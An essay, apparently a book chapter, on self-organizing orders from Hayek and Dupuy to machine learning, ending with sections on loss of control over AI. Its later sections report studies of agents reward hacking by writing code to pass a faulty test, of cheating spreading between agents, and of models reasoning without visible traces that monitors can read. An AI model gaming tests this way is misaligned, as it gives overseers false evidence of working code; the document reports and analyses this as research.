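Girard thought that sacrifice no longer keeps the peace, so something else has to. In 1979 Dupuy and Dumouchel proposed that the market does. Dupuy returned to the idea in *Le sacrifice et l'envie* ("Sacrifice and Envy", 1992), a critical study of the liberal tradition. Two of its main figures, the eighteenth-century Scottish moral philosopher Adam Smith and the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), believed that a society can arrive at a good order without anyone planning it. Dupuy agreed that order can arise without a plan, but he did not think it had to be good.

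Dupuy still preferred Smith and Hayek to later economists. Baslé (1996) explains in *Le libéralisme, cet inconnu* that Dupuy thought modern economics too individualist to deal properly with envy or fairness. Smith and Hayek came closer to what he was looking for, an order that people produce together but that stands at a distance from them and shapes them in turn.

### Prices, rules and feedback

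Hayek called such an order spontaneous. He liked a phrase from Smith's contemporary Adam Ferguson, who wrote of institutions that result from human action but not from human design. Language is an example, since millions of speakers make it without planning it, and prices are another. In a 1945 article, Hayek imagined that tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. He thought rules such as respect for property had also developed this way, and that people followed them without understanding how they helped.

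Oliva's *The Road to Servomechanisms* (2015) traces how cybernetics entered this theory. Hayek first used it in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology with an introduction by Heinrich Klüver, who had taken part in the Macy meetings. There he used negative feedback to explain how people can act with a purpose. He later applied the same idea to a question he had raised in 1937, when he asked how the separate plans of many people come to fit together and admitted that he was still largely in the dark about it. His later answer was that people act on expectations and change their plans when those expectations prove wrong, which narrows the gap between what they expect and what happens. He no longer required a perfect fit, and spoke of "order" where most economists spoke of equilibrium.

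The biologist Garrett Hardin, whom Hayek read, had drawn this loop in 1959 for both prices and evolution. Merchants go bankrupt if they charge so much that they have too few customers, or so little that they have too many. The survivors have found roughly the right price. Hardin called the failures "waste" and thought the loop could not work without them. An infinitely wise planner could set the right price at once, but no such planner is known to exist.

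Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, thought the market had no such self-correction, and pointed to its booms and slumps. Oliva notes that Wiener looked for society's means of communication in newspapers, schools and telephones, and overlooked prices. That criticism is fair, but Wiener was right that a loop can push in the correcting direction without ever settling. Suppose farmers decide how much wheat to sow based on last year's price, which was 4 euros above the level where supply and demand balance. They sow too much, and the next price falls below that level. If each deviation is half as large as the one before, the deviations run 4, −2, 1, −0.5, and the price settles near that level. If each is one and a half times as large, they run 4, −6, 9, −13.5, and the swings keep growing. Wiener had seen something similar during the war, when his prototype for aiming anti-aircraft guns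 sometimes overcorrected and swung violently from side to side.

Hayek did state a condition that covers this case. He wrote that feedback brings people's plans into line with each other so long as current prices give some indication of future ones. In the second wheat market, current prices give a misleading indication, so how widely the theory applies depends on how often real markets meet the condition.

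### A market as a closed system

In his tribute to Varela, Dupuy says he reconstructed Hayek's philosophy in terms of organizational closure, Varela's other name for operational closure. He says this was "especially easy" because Hayek had learned early about cybernetics and self-organizing systems. It was probably also easy because similar ideas had developed independently in the two theories. Oliva finds no evidence that second-order cybernetics significantly influenced Hayek. In 1988 Hayek listed autopoiesis among the new kinds of research on self-maintaining orders, and said there were so many that he had been able to study only a few closely.

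The restatement removes a difficulty in the comparison with a thermostat. Somebody sets a thermostat's target temperature, but nobody sets the price of tin. Each buyer takes the current price as given and decides how much to buy, and these decisions together produce the next price, so the network supplies its own point of reference. In *Crisis and the Sacred*, Dupuy treats prices as the simplest case of self-transcendence in an economy, because people experience them as if they came from outside.

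The stricter definition of closure, which requires a system to produce its own causes, fits a market less well, since trading doesn't produce the traders. But even a market that met it might not be working well, because closure means only that the network keeps itself going, and a slump can do that too. In an example Dupuy takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, firms that expect no customers don't hire, and workers who expect no wages don't buy, so both expectations come true.

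Suppose one of ten firms hires workers for 1,000 euros a week while the other nine wait. The workers spend their wages evenly across all ten firms, so the firm that hired them gets back 100 euros and loses 900. If all ten hire, each gets its 1,000 euros back. The slump can persist even though every firm acts reasonably, because none can end it alone.

Dupuy also argues that the market's critics have contradicted themselves. They used to complain that the market regulates itself and so escapes democratic control, but after the crash of 2008 they complained that it can't regulate itself. In his view, a market always organizes itself, even during a panic, and the result may be disastrous for efficiency and justice.

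### Wealth, sympathy and envy

Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) rests morality on sympathy, while *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) rests the economy on self-love. Most scholars reconcile this apparent contradiction by saying that sympathy governs moral life and selfishness governs business. Dupuy, in *The Self-Deconstruction of the Liberal Order*, thinks this misreads both "sympathy" and "self-love".

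Smith used "sympathy" to mean the impulse to imagine ourselves in another person's place and so come to feel as they do, rather than kindness. We also imagine how we look from that place, and we approve of our own conduct to the extent that a spectator would. If nobody is watching, we imagine an impartial spectator, whom Smith called "the man within". Dupuy therefore reads self-love as sympathy directed back at ourselves, because we love ourselves to the extent that we can share the spectator's good opinion of us.

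This is a virtue as long as a person wants to deserve praise. But she may come to want the praise itself, from real people, and there are quicker ways to get that than being good, such as getting rich. Smith had a low opinion of the pleasures that money buys, and thought people pursue wealth because it wins them the sympathy of those without it. The onlookers wrongly believe that riches make their owner happy, so they give him the admiration he wanted.

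To keep it, he has to own things that others want, and let them see that he does. Their sympathy with his good fortune then becomes hard to tell from envy. Smith had attacked Bernard de Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* traced public prosperity to private vices such as vanity and envy. Dupuy concludes that Smith ended up, against his will, with much the same system. He points to a chapter on how admiration for the rich corrupts our moral sentiments, which Smith added to the last edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* shortly before his death.

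Dupuy then draws on Girard. Suppose two neighbours each produce goods worth 100 euros a day. One works harder to outshine the other and reaches 120, and the other catches up. Together they now produce 240 euros' worth instead of 200, and neither has gained rank. Their rivalry is as strong as ever, but they now compete through work, whereas two centuries earlier they might have feuded. In this sense, Dupuy says, the economy "contains" violence in both meanings of the word. Webb (1995), in *Mimesis, Evolution, and Differentiation of Consciousness*, quotes Dupuy's description of market society as "both a stable order and a state of permanent crisis".

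Dupuy draws on the historian Albert Hirschman, who showed that the eighteenth-century writers Montesquieu and James Steuart, a Scottish economist, expected the pursuit of gain to tame the passions that led to civil war. They thought a merchant preoccupied with his accounts would be predictable and have little interest in glory. Capitalism's first defenders recommended this condition as a remedy for those passions, and later critics called it alienation.

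Dupuy's reading of Smith is weakest on envy. He is right that people in Smith seek wealth for the sake of how others look at them, but he has less evidence that envy drives Smith's economy. *Sympathie et envie selon David Hume et Adam Smith* points out that Smith treated envy as an exception to the general rule that we naturally share other people's joy. *Smith and Rousseau on envy in commercial societies* argues that Smith, unlike Rousseau, did not see envy as a major threat to such societies, and defines it as a painful and malevolent feeling caused by an unfavourable comparison. By that definition, a man who wants a house like his neighbour's isn't envious unless he also resents the neighbour for having it, and wanting the house is enough to make him work. Smith did write that even a man's best friends may envy him if he gets rich overnight, but he thought a gradual rise provokes much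 less envy.

No reading of Smith can show whether markets reduce violence. Webb suggests Girard might have said that people could not have begun to trade until something else had made peace between them.

Hayek had his own reason to think that markets calm resentment. As Dupuy explains it, a person who loses a job or a business through the market knows that nobody intended it, and so does not feel humiliated. Smith's psychology makes this doubtful. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the poor man is ashamed of his poverty because other people take no notice of him, and they can ignore him without having caused his poverty.

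### How a crowd settles on the wrong rule

Hayek admitted that nobody can see where a spontaneous order is going. He trusted it because of his theory of cultural evolution, in which groups with better rules prosper and grow, and other groups copy them. In *Le sacrifice et l'envie*, Dupuy objects that Hayek gives evolution the role that believers used to give providence. Rules spread by imitation, and what a group of imitators ends up doing depends on who happened to go first, as in Pólya's urn. A rule may therefore have survived only because it got an early lead.

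This can happen even when people are neither vain nor foolish. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described what economists now call an informational cascade, in which sensible people ignore what they know because of what others have done. Suppose farmers in a valley must choose between sowing early and sowing late. Each has tried both on a small plot, and the better date yielded more in 70 per cent of these trials. They decide one after another, before anyone harvests, and each sees what the earlier farmers chose but not how their trials turned out.

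The first farmer follows her own trial, and the second follows his, even if it disagrees with her choice, because the evidence is then evenly balanced and he trusts his own plot. Suppose both sow early, but the third farmer's plot favoured late sowing. She can infer that both of their trials favoured early. Her result cancels one of theirs, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that early is better, so she sows early too. She would have done so whatever her plot had shown, so the fourth farmer learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was, so even a thousand farmers sowing early provide no more evidence than the first two did.

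| First two farmers | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the better date | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone follows them |
| Both choose the worse date | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone follows them |
| They choose different dates | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The next two farmers start afresh |

The valley ends up with the worse date in 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) of cases, or about 16 per cent. A farmer who relied only on her own plot would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so following custom cuts her risk nearly in half. This supports Hayek's view that tradition is often a better guide than the judgment of the person who questions it. But copying leaves most of the farmers' knowledge unused. If 101 farmers had shown one another their results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

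### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

In a 2006 paper, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used an artificial music market to compare popularity with something like quality. They offered the same 48 songs to eight separate groups of participants, and measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among participants who couldn't see anyone else's choices.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th for quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another. Watts later wrote that a song in the top five for quality had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five for popularity.

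Salganik and Watts then tested whether making a song look popular can make it popular. In an experiment published in 2008, with about 12,000 participants, they inverted the chart partway through, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking became at least partly true. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded less music overall, as one would expect if the chart kept leading them to songs they didn't like.

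In 2012, Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found a likely reason for the recovery. The charts influenced which songs people listened to, but once people had heard a song, its popularity made no real difference to whether they downloaded it. Listeners could check the crowd's opinion for themselves in three minutes, while the farmers had to wait until the harvest. In 2019, Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed experiments in which early influence had strongly favoured the inferior option, and found that the better one gained ground in all of them. In a new, longer experiment, the better option eventually took the lead in every trial.

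These results weaken Dupuy's argument where people can easily try something before adopting it, but the argument still mostly holds for a marriage custom or a constitution, which nobody can try first. Even when a crowd corrects its own mistakes, the correction may take longer than its members can wait.

### What Hayek's defenders can answer

Hayek's best argument is about prices, but neither the farmers nor the listeners had to pay a price that changed with demand. Suppose the farmers can trade a ticket that pays 100 euros if early sowing turns out to be better. After two farmers have acted on trials that favoured early, the chance that early is better is 0.49/0.58, so the ticket costs about 84.50 euros. The third farmer, whose plot favoured late, values it at only 70 euros, so she sells, and everyone can infer her result from the sale. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky proved in 1998 that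 a price that adjusts in this way prevents a cascade in simple markets. They also found that herding can return when traders are unsure about the asset's value and also about something else, such as how well informed the others are.

The ticket also rewards anyone who knows that the crowd is wrong. Real markets offer this reward too, but trying to collect it can be risky. Suppose a trader knows that a share selling for 100 euros is worth 50. She borrows one, sells it, and plans to buy it back after the price falls. If she has 60 euros in reserve and the price first climbs to 160, she loses her reserve before the price falls. She may make more money by buying the share and selling it to somebody else at 150. In Keynes's slump there is no mistake to correct, because the firms that expect no customers are right.

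Nobody can sell a custom short, so Hayek needed a different mechanism for correcting rules, and he relied on competition between groups. The arithmetic of the cascade supports him here. If twenty valleys decide separately, about three will settle on the worse date, and after the harvest those three can see that their neighbours have more grain, and switch. But if the valleys copied one another before the harvest, they are one large crowd, with the same 16 per cent chance of being wrong together. Groups also have to be able to see one another's results. The eight worlds of the music market could not correct one another, because nobody in one world saw the charts of the others.

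Competition between groups also selects for whatever makes a group grow, which may be skill at conquest. It doesn't explain why anyone would follow a rule that helps the group at their own expense. The economist Viktor Vanberg argued in 1986 that Hayek had mixed two incompatible explanations, that individuals learn the rules that serve them and that selection favours whole groups. The philosopher Robert Nadeau defended Hayek on this subject in *COSMOS + TAXIS* (2016), a journal devoted to emergent order.

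Hayek's defenders can also ask what Dupuy would put in the market's place. A planner who sets the sowing date for the whole valley based on one trial will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the cascade. Real planners have done worse. In 1958 the Chinese government began to make farmers plant seedlings far more densely than they ever had. The policy reduced yields and contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Such an order also applies to every village at once, so no neighbour can expose the mistake by doing something different and getting a better harvest.

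This is a strong argument against central planning, which Dupuy was not proposing, but it doesn't show that unplanned outcomes are the best people can achieve. The farmers would do better than under the planner or in the cascade if there were a board in the village square where they all had to write the results of their trials. Each farmer would still decide when to sow. Hayek might well have approved of the board, since he wanted the state to maintain the legal framework that markets need, but someone would have to set it up deliberately.

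## Engineers who want to be surprised: loss of control as a design aim, from the 2000s

Hayek trusted orders that nobody had planned, and by the 2000s some admirers of new technology were recommending a similar trust in machines. This alarmed Dupuy. In an essay from around 2008, which Metanexus published as *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, he argues that engineers had begun to treat loss of control as a goal. He was writing about nanotechnology, whose promoters hoped to rebuild nature atom by atom, but his argument applies to any attempt to build a machine that organizes itself.

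### Why the engineer wants a surprise

Dupuy traces the problem to a conflict between two mathematicians at the start of cybernetics. In his account, Wiener stood for control, mastery and design. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, describes Wiener's wartime attempt to build a machine to aim anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane's height, and the pilot was free to turn in that time. To reduce this uncertainty, the machine was to predict statistically where the plane would be when the shell arrived, based on its earlier positions.

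John von Neumann was interested in complexity and self-organization, and argued in 1948 that a machine above a certain level of complication could build machines more complicated than itself. Dupuy thinks cybernetics never reconciled designing a machine with making it autonomous, because the engineer has to specify the machine and also leave it free to depart from that specification.

Dupuy holds that the essential property of a self-organizing system is its ability to make something radically new. If an engineer could foresee everything her system would do, nothing it did would be new to her, so she succeeds only if it surprises her. She therefore sets out to build something she does not master. Dupuy concludes that we will lose control of our creations "by design", whereas the sorcerer's apprentice lost control of his enchanted broom by mistake.

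Dupuy quotes Kevin Kelly as evidence that people wanted this. Kelly wrote that "the power of a technology is proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness". Dupuy introduces him as an applied physicist, but Kelly is a writer who helped launch *Wired* magazine. His remark is therefore better evidence of how people promoted new technology than of what engineers were trying to do.

Dupuy also cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she wrote that scientists no longer only observed nature but also started processes that would never have occurred without them, some perhaps irreversible. She had been struck by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's remark that basic research was what he was doing when he did not know what he was doing. Dupuy takes the wish to be surprised from Kelly and the idea of consequences that nobody can undo from Arendt. His argument needs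 both, and he moves from one to the other very quickly.

Like Castoriadis, he also thinks a free society depends on some principle of self-limitation, but he fears that people who regard the mind as a machine to be rebuilt will have no grounds for setting limits. This seems too pessimistic, since a surgeon can treat the heart as a pump and still ask the patient for permission to operate.

### Surprise without loss of control

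The first premise is too strong. A fertilized hen's egg organizes itself, and it predictably becomes a chicken. An engineer who wanted a machine to assemble itself as reliably as an embryo does would count a surprise as a failure. Kelly's rule also has exceptions. Smallpox vaccination changed the world because it had much the same effect every time.

Dupuy is right about machines whose purpose is to find something new, but being surprised by what they produce is not the same as losing control of what follows. The author of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, since if she could, she would play as well as it does. But all the program can do is choose moves, and she can switch it off. When people call something "out of control", they may mean that they can't predict it, that they don't understand it, or that they can't stop or correct it. Any one of these can be true without the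 others:

| | Can people predict what it does? | Do they understand how it works? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aspirin in 1950 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A solid-fuel rocket booster after ignition | Yes | Yes | No |

Dupuy's argument shows at most that the engineer wants a "no" in the first column. A "no" in the last column requires another premise, such as Arendt's, that nobody can reverse the process once it has begun. That premise is plausible for an artificial microbe that escapes and multiplies, but false for the chess program. Engineers decide separately whether to build something that will surprise them and where to let it act.

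### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener is an odd champion of control, because he wrote one of the clearest early warnings about losing it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it.

His main example was a checkers program. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as the lead in pieces and the number of moves available, each multiplied by a weight. From time to time it reviews past games, calculates which weights would best separate the wins from the losses, and uses them in later games.

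Suppose the weights start at 5 for a piece and 1 for each available move. A capture that gains one piece but loses four available moves scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the program prefers it to a quiet move that scores 0. If the program then uses its past games to raise the second weight to 2 by itself, the same capture scores 5 − 8 = −3, and the program passes it up. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, a program of this kind could beat the person who wrote it.

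Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but feared that they would do so too late. If somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient can't stand because his muscles, though sound, send back no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, a person with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

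This supplies a step that Dupuy's argument lacks. If a machine acts fast enough, people who don't understand it may in effect be unable to stop it, whether or not anybody wanted to be surprised. Wiener also worried that a machine that learned to fight from a war game with badly chosen rules might win on points at the cost of national survival. He advised people to make sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

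Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or consider the human will an illusion.

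Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But he also recalled that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he wrongly expected them to remain severely limited. This lends some support to Wiener's fears, since his original reason for being calm was false.

Samuel was right in the same sense as Ashby was about self-organizing machines. He had written the rule for changing the weights, and that rule never changed. But the weights came from the games, and he could not predict them from the rule alone. A machine also does not need a will to do what Wiener feared. It can bankrupt the owner of the bottle factory whether or not it could have goals of its own.

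### Machines that learn what nobody wrote

Samuel's program weighed named features, so he could read the list of weights and see, for instance, that it had learned to give mobility more weight. The engineers who build a large language model choose the network's structure, the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights. But the model has billions of weights and nobody gives any of them a meaning, so the programmer's rules now specify how the model learns but very little of what it learns.

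Interpretability researchers study trained models to work out what they have learned. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team long hoped to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Smith and seven colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier. These changes of plan do not prove that a complete account is impossible, and Lindsey also gives a more urgent reason for Anthropic's change, that models are already misbehaving and somebody has to find out why. For now, people use these models without fully understanding how they work.

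Wiener's patient with ataxia is a closer comparison in one respect. Supervisors follow what a model is doing partly by reading its written reasoning, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

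The developers do not say they want any of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do. Developers do want surprising answers, because a model that gave only answers its makers already knew would be useless for research. They can check an unexpected proof line by line. In his slogan, Kelly treats wanting such answers as wanting machines that nobody can correct.

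Dupuy could reply that stated aims count for little. The same Anthropic document reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems, and he could argue that people who continue while knowing they may lose control have accepted that loss. This is a serious charge, but it is different from saying that they want to lose control. An engineer who accepts the risk would still welcome a better off switch, whereas one who wanted the machine out of control would have to refuse it.

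### A letter that nobody chose

Testing a single machine may not reveal what many machines will do together. Two recent studies show how groups of AI agents can behave in ways nobody planned. Both draw their theory from research on conventions and social influence rather than from Dupuy.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15, and groups of 200 reached agreement too.

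Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. To find out why, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time at first, close enough to even to be chance, but 56.3 per cent of the time by its third game. A copy that had played M and then Q, and missed its partner both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while a copy that had played Q and then M, and also missed both times, went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. The preference appeared only once the copies had a history, and each successful match on M then made the next one more likely.

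Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, that interaction can also override a preference the model already has, and that the outcome depends on group size.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement is spontaneous. They point to a rule in the simulation's code that keeps the last matching word, which makes further matches more likely. They also gave the game's instructions to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the strategy. The models may only have been reproducing patterns from training data about such games.

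Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in a *Reply* that each model operated on the assumption that it had a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. No textbook on coordination games recommends M over Q, either. The critics are right that agreement itself is unremarkable, since much simpler programs also reach it, but their objection does not explain the bias.

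Although nobody chose M, the researchers had not lost control. After 40 runs they could predict which letter would usually win. They could also replace an established letter by adding enough agents that always used the other one. The share required ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

### A cheat that spread

The second study concerns behaviour that the instructions explicitly forbade. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. An agent could honestly submit a correct program anyway or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

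Agents that worked alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it. This is close to Wiener's imitation of a purpose, because the person setting the task wants correct programs but has promised to accept any program that passes the visible tests.

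The "accepted" label explains only part of the copying. Even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who cheated fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

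Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. On another, no agent copied the cheat. The response also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

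This illustrates Wiener's kind of trouble better than Dupuy's. Nobody wanted the agents to be surprising in this way, and people could still correct them, but the timing mattered. When the record did not yet show a verdict on a cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, compared with 82 per cent when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

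## Can self-organizing machines acquire goals of their own? From the 2000s to 2026

Samuel held that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer. This is easy to accept for his checkers program, but harder for the agents that disobeyed their instructions by cheating on Vaid's programming problems. Whether such agents have goals of their own depends partly on which of three claims we mean: that a machine behaves as if it pursued a goal, that the goal arose in the machine without anyone putting it there, or that reaching the goal matters to the machine.

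A heat-seeking missile behaves as if it had a goal. It turns when the plane turns, and it can reach the same plane from many launch positions. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) explains such behaviour by treating a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, one that needs a flow of energy to keep going. The system compensates for disturbances unless they push it out of the region from which it returns to the attractor. If the plane gets beyond the range of the missile's sensor, for example, the missile misses.

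The missile's path doesn't fully reveal its goal, though. As long as the plane is the hottest thing in the sky, a missile that tracks planes and one that tracks heat would fly the same way. The pilot can find out which kind it is by dropping a flare.

Whether a goal came from the system itself or from someone outside it is often a matter of degree. *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which somebody imposes on a system, from derivative goals, which the system derives from them. For example, a chess program told only to win may set out to trap a rook. Almost any program that plans has derivative goals, so they are weak evidence of independence.

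On whether a goal matters to the machine, Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that intentional behaviour can succeed or fail, and ask how a system could have its own norms for success and failure. A missile that misses has failed only by the standards of the people who fired it. AI researchers mostly leave this question aside. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, for example, uses "motivations" to mean features inside a model that influence its output, and states that the term does not imply felt desires.

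### Atlan's search for intention without a mind

Atlan's networks of the 1980s sorted sequences of 0s and 1s, but only the researchers had a reason to call this recognition. Atlan wanted a network that would also supply the goal. In *Self-organizing networks* (2000), he distinguished weak, strong and intentional self-organization. He then worked on the intentional form with Yoram Louzoun, a mathematician at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Their paper, *The emergence of goals in a self-organizing network* (2007), presents what its subtitle calls a "non-mentalist" model of intentional actions. A later chapter, *Emergence of Intentional Procedures in Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (2010), examines whether a network can organize itself so that its dynamics produce not only structures and functions that nobody programmed, but also goals "set up and achieved by themselves".

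They propose that a network reaches some states by chance and remembers them, and that these states become its goals. A baby does something similar when she flails an arm, happens to hit a rattle, and later hits it again on purpose.

A small invented network shows how this could work without a mind. It has eight states, A to H, and its wiring always takes it from C to F. Suppose it starts in C by chance and moves to F, and a memory stores the two states in order. Later, stray activity revives the record of F. A second mechanism then switches the network between states at random until it reaches C, and the wiring takes it to F again. F was only an effect of C the first time, but now the network enters C because C leads to F, even though it never has to picture F or want it.

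The memory also needs a rule for what to keep, because keeping every state would give the network eight goals and no way of choosing among them. Suppose it keeps the state the network has reached most often. An early accident can then give F a small lead. Once F is a goal, the network goes there more often and the lead grows, much as drawing a blue ball early from Pólya's urn makes later blue draws more likely. The network would then have a goal that its designer didn't choose and couldn't have predicted.

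In a modest sense, then, the goal arose in the network. But the designer decided that frequent states would become goals, just as von Foerster decided which magnets would stick. Nothing happens to the network if it never reaches F again, and it would run just as well if its memory were erased. Atlan and Louzoun's approach therefore deals with the origin of a goal but not with its importance to the system.

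### Must a goal's owner have something to lose?

Enactivists, who developed Varela's later work, don't think the two can be separated. They argue that a goal requires a standard of success, which belongs to a system only if the system's own existence depends on meeting it. A bacterium meets this condition because it is operationally closed and falls apart when its processes stop. A machine that stays intact whether it succeeds or fails is working to somebody else's standard. Ezequiel Di Paolo used this argument to examine robots with homeostasis in 2003, and Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied it to AI in 2009. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has argued that language models only imitate agency.

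Homeostasis makes a good test because it seems to give a robot something to protect. A robot could work like Ashby's homeostat, with artificial neurons whose firing has to stay within certain limits, and be wired so that firing stays within them only while the robot is approaching a light. If somebody swaps its left and right sensors, an injury its designer never considered, the robot will at first steer away from the light. Its firing then leaves the limits, and its connections keep changing until it approaches the light again.

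The designer still chose the limits, however, and a robot that fails to recover just goes on changing its connections. Making it find its own charger would make failure slightly more serious, but unlike a starved bacterium, a robot that has had a flat battery for a year can work again once it is recharged.

By this standard a language model has even less at stake, because its weights stay the same whether its answers are good or bad. A company may delete a model that does badly, but the company is then the one judging the answers. Its decision doesn't give the model an interest in answering well, just as culling the hens that lay the fewest eggs doesn't give hens an interest in laying.

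This criterion fits bacteria better than it fits people. A woman who runs into a burning house to save her child is clearly pursuing a goal of her own, even though it may kill her. An enactivist can answer that only a being with a life to maintain could have come to care about anything, and that its caring can then extend to other things. This may be true, but it is a claim about how caring begins. A single case of caring that began another way would refute it, and the definition of closure can't rule out such a case.

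A critic can also accept everything the enactivists say about ownership and still reject their criterion as a guide to what a machine will do. The missile has no stake in hitting the plane, and it destroys itself if it succeeds. It is dangerous because its sensor and fins let it compensate for most of what the pilot can do.

### How training can spread what nobody rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. As in the box of magnetic cubes, chance supplies the variety and something else determines what lasts. Since developers write the grader, one might expect the trained model to have only the goals they gave it.

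Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show why it can contain more. Take any trait that an observer can score in an answer, such as whether the answer agrees with the user. Let s be the trait's score and P the probability of each answer. The average level of the trait is

T = Σ P·s

A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω. Since the probabilities add up to 1 before and after, the average of ω is 1, and the change in the trait is

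ΔT = Σ ω·P·s − Σ P·s = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common whenever training makes the answers that have it more likely on average, whatever the reason. If a model agrees with the user in half its answers, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This can happen even when agreement plays no part in the grading, if the answers that agree also tend to be right. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

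Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that had to answer arithmetic questions with four options each. Each question came with a hint from the user, which was right 10 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. The grader rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers later gave the models only wrong hints, those from runs where at least half the hints had been right followed almost all of them, and the formula closely matched how the habit had grown. A model that is bad at arithmetic benefits from following hints that are right half the time, because blind guessing gets only a quarter of such questions right.

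The growth of a trait also depends on how common it was to start with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of training as

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average they score, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 2 per cent of answers with an advantage of 1 gets the same push as one in 20 per cent with an advantage of 0.1, and a behaviour that never occurs gets none. Using starting prevalence and advantage together, the report's developers could predict more accurately which behaviours training would strengthen.

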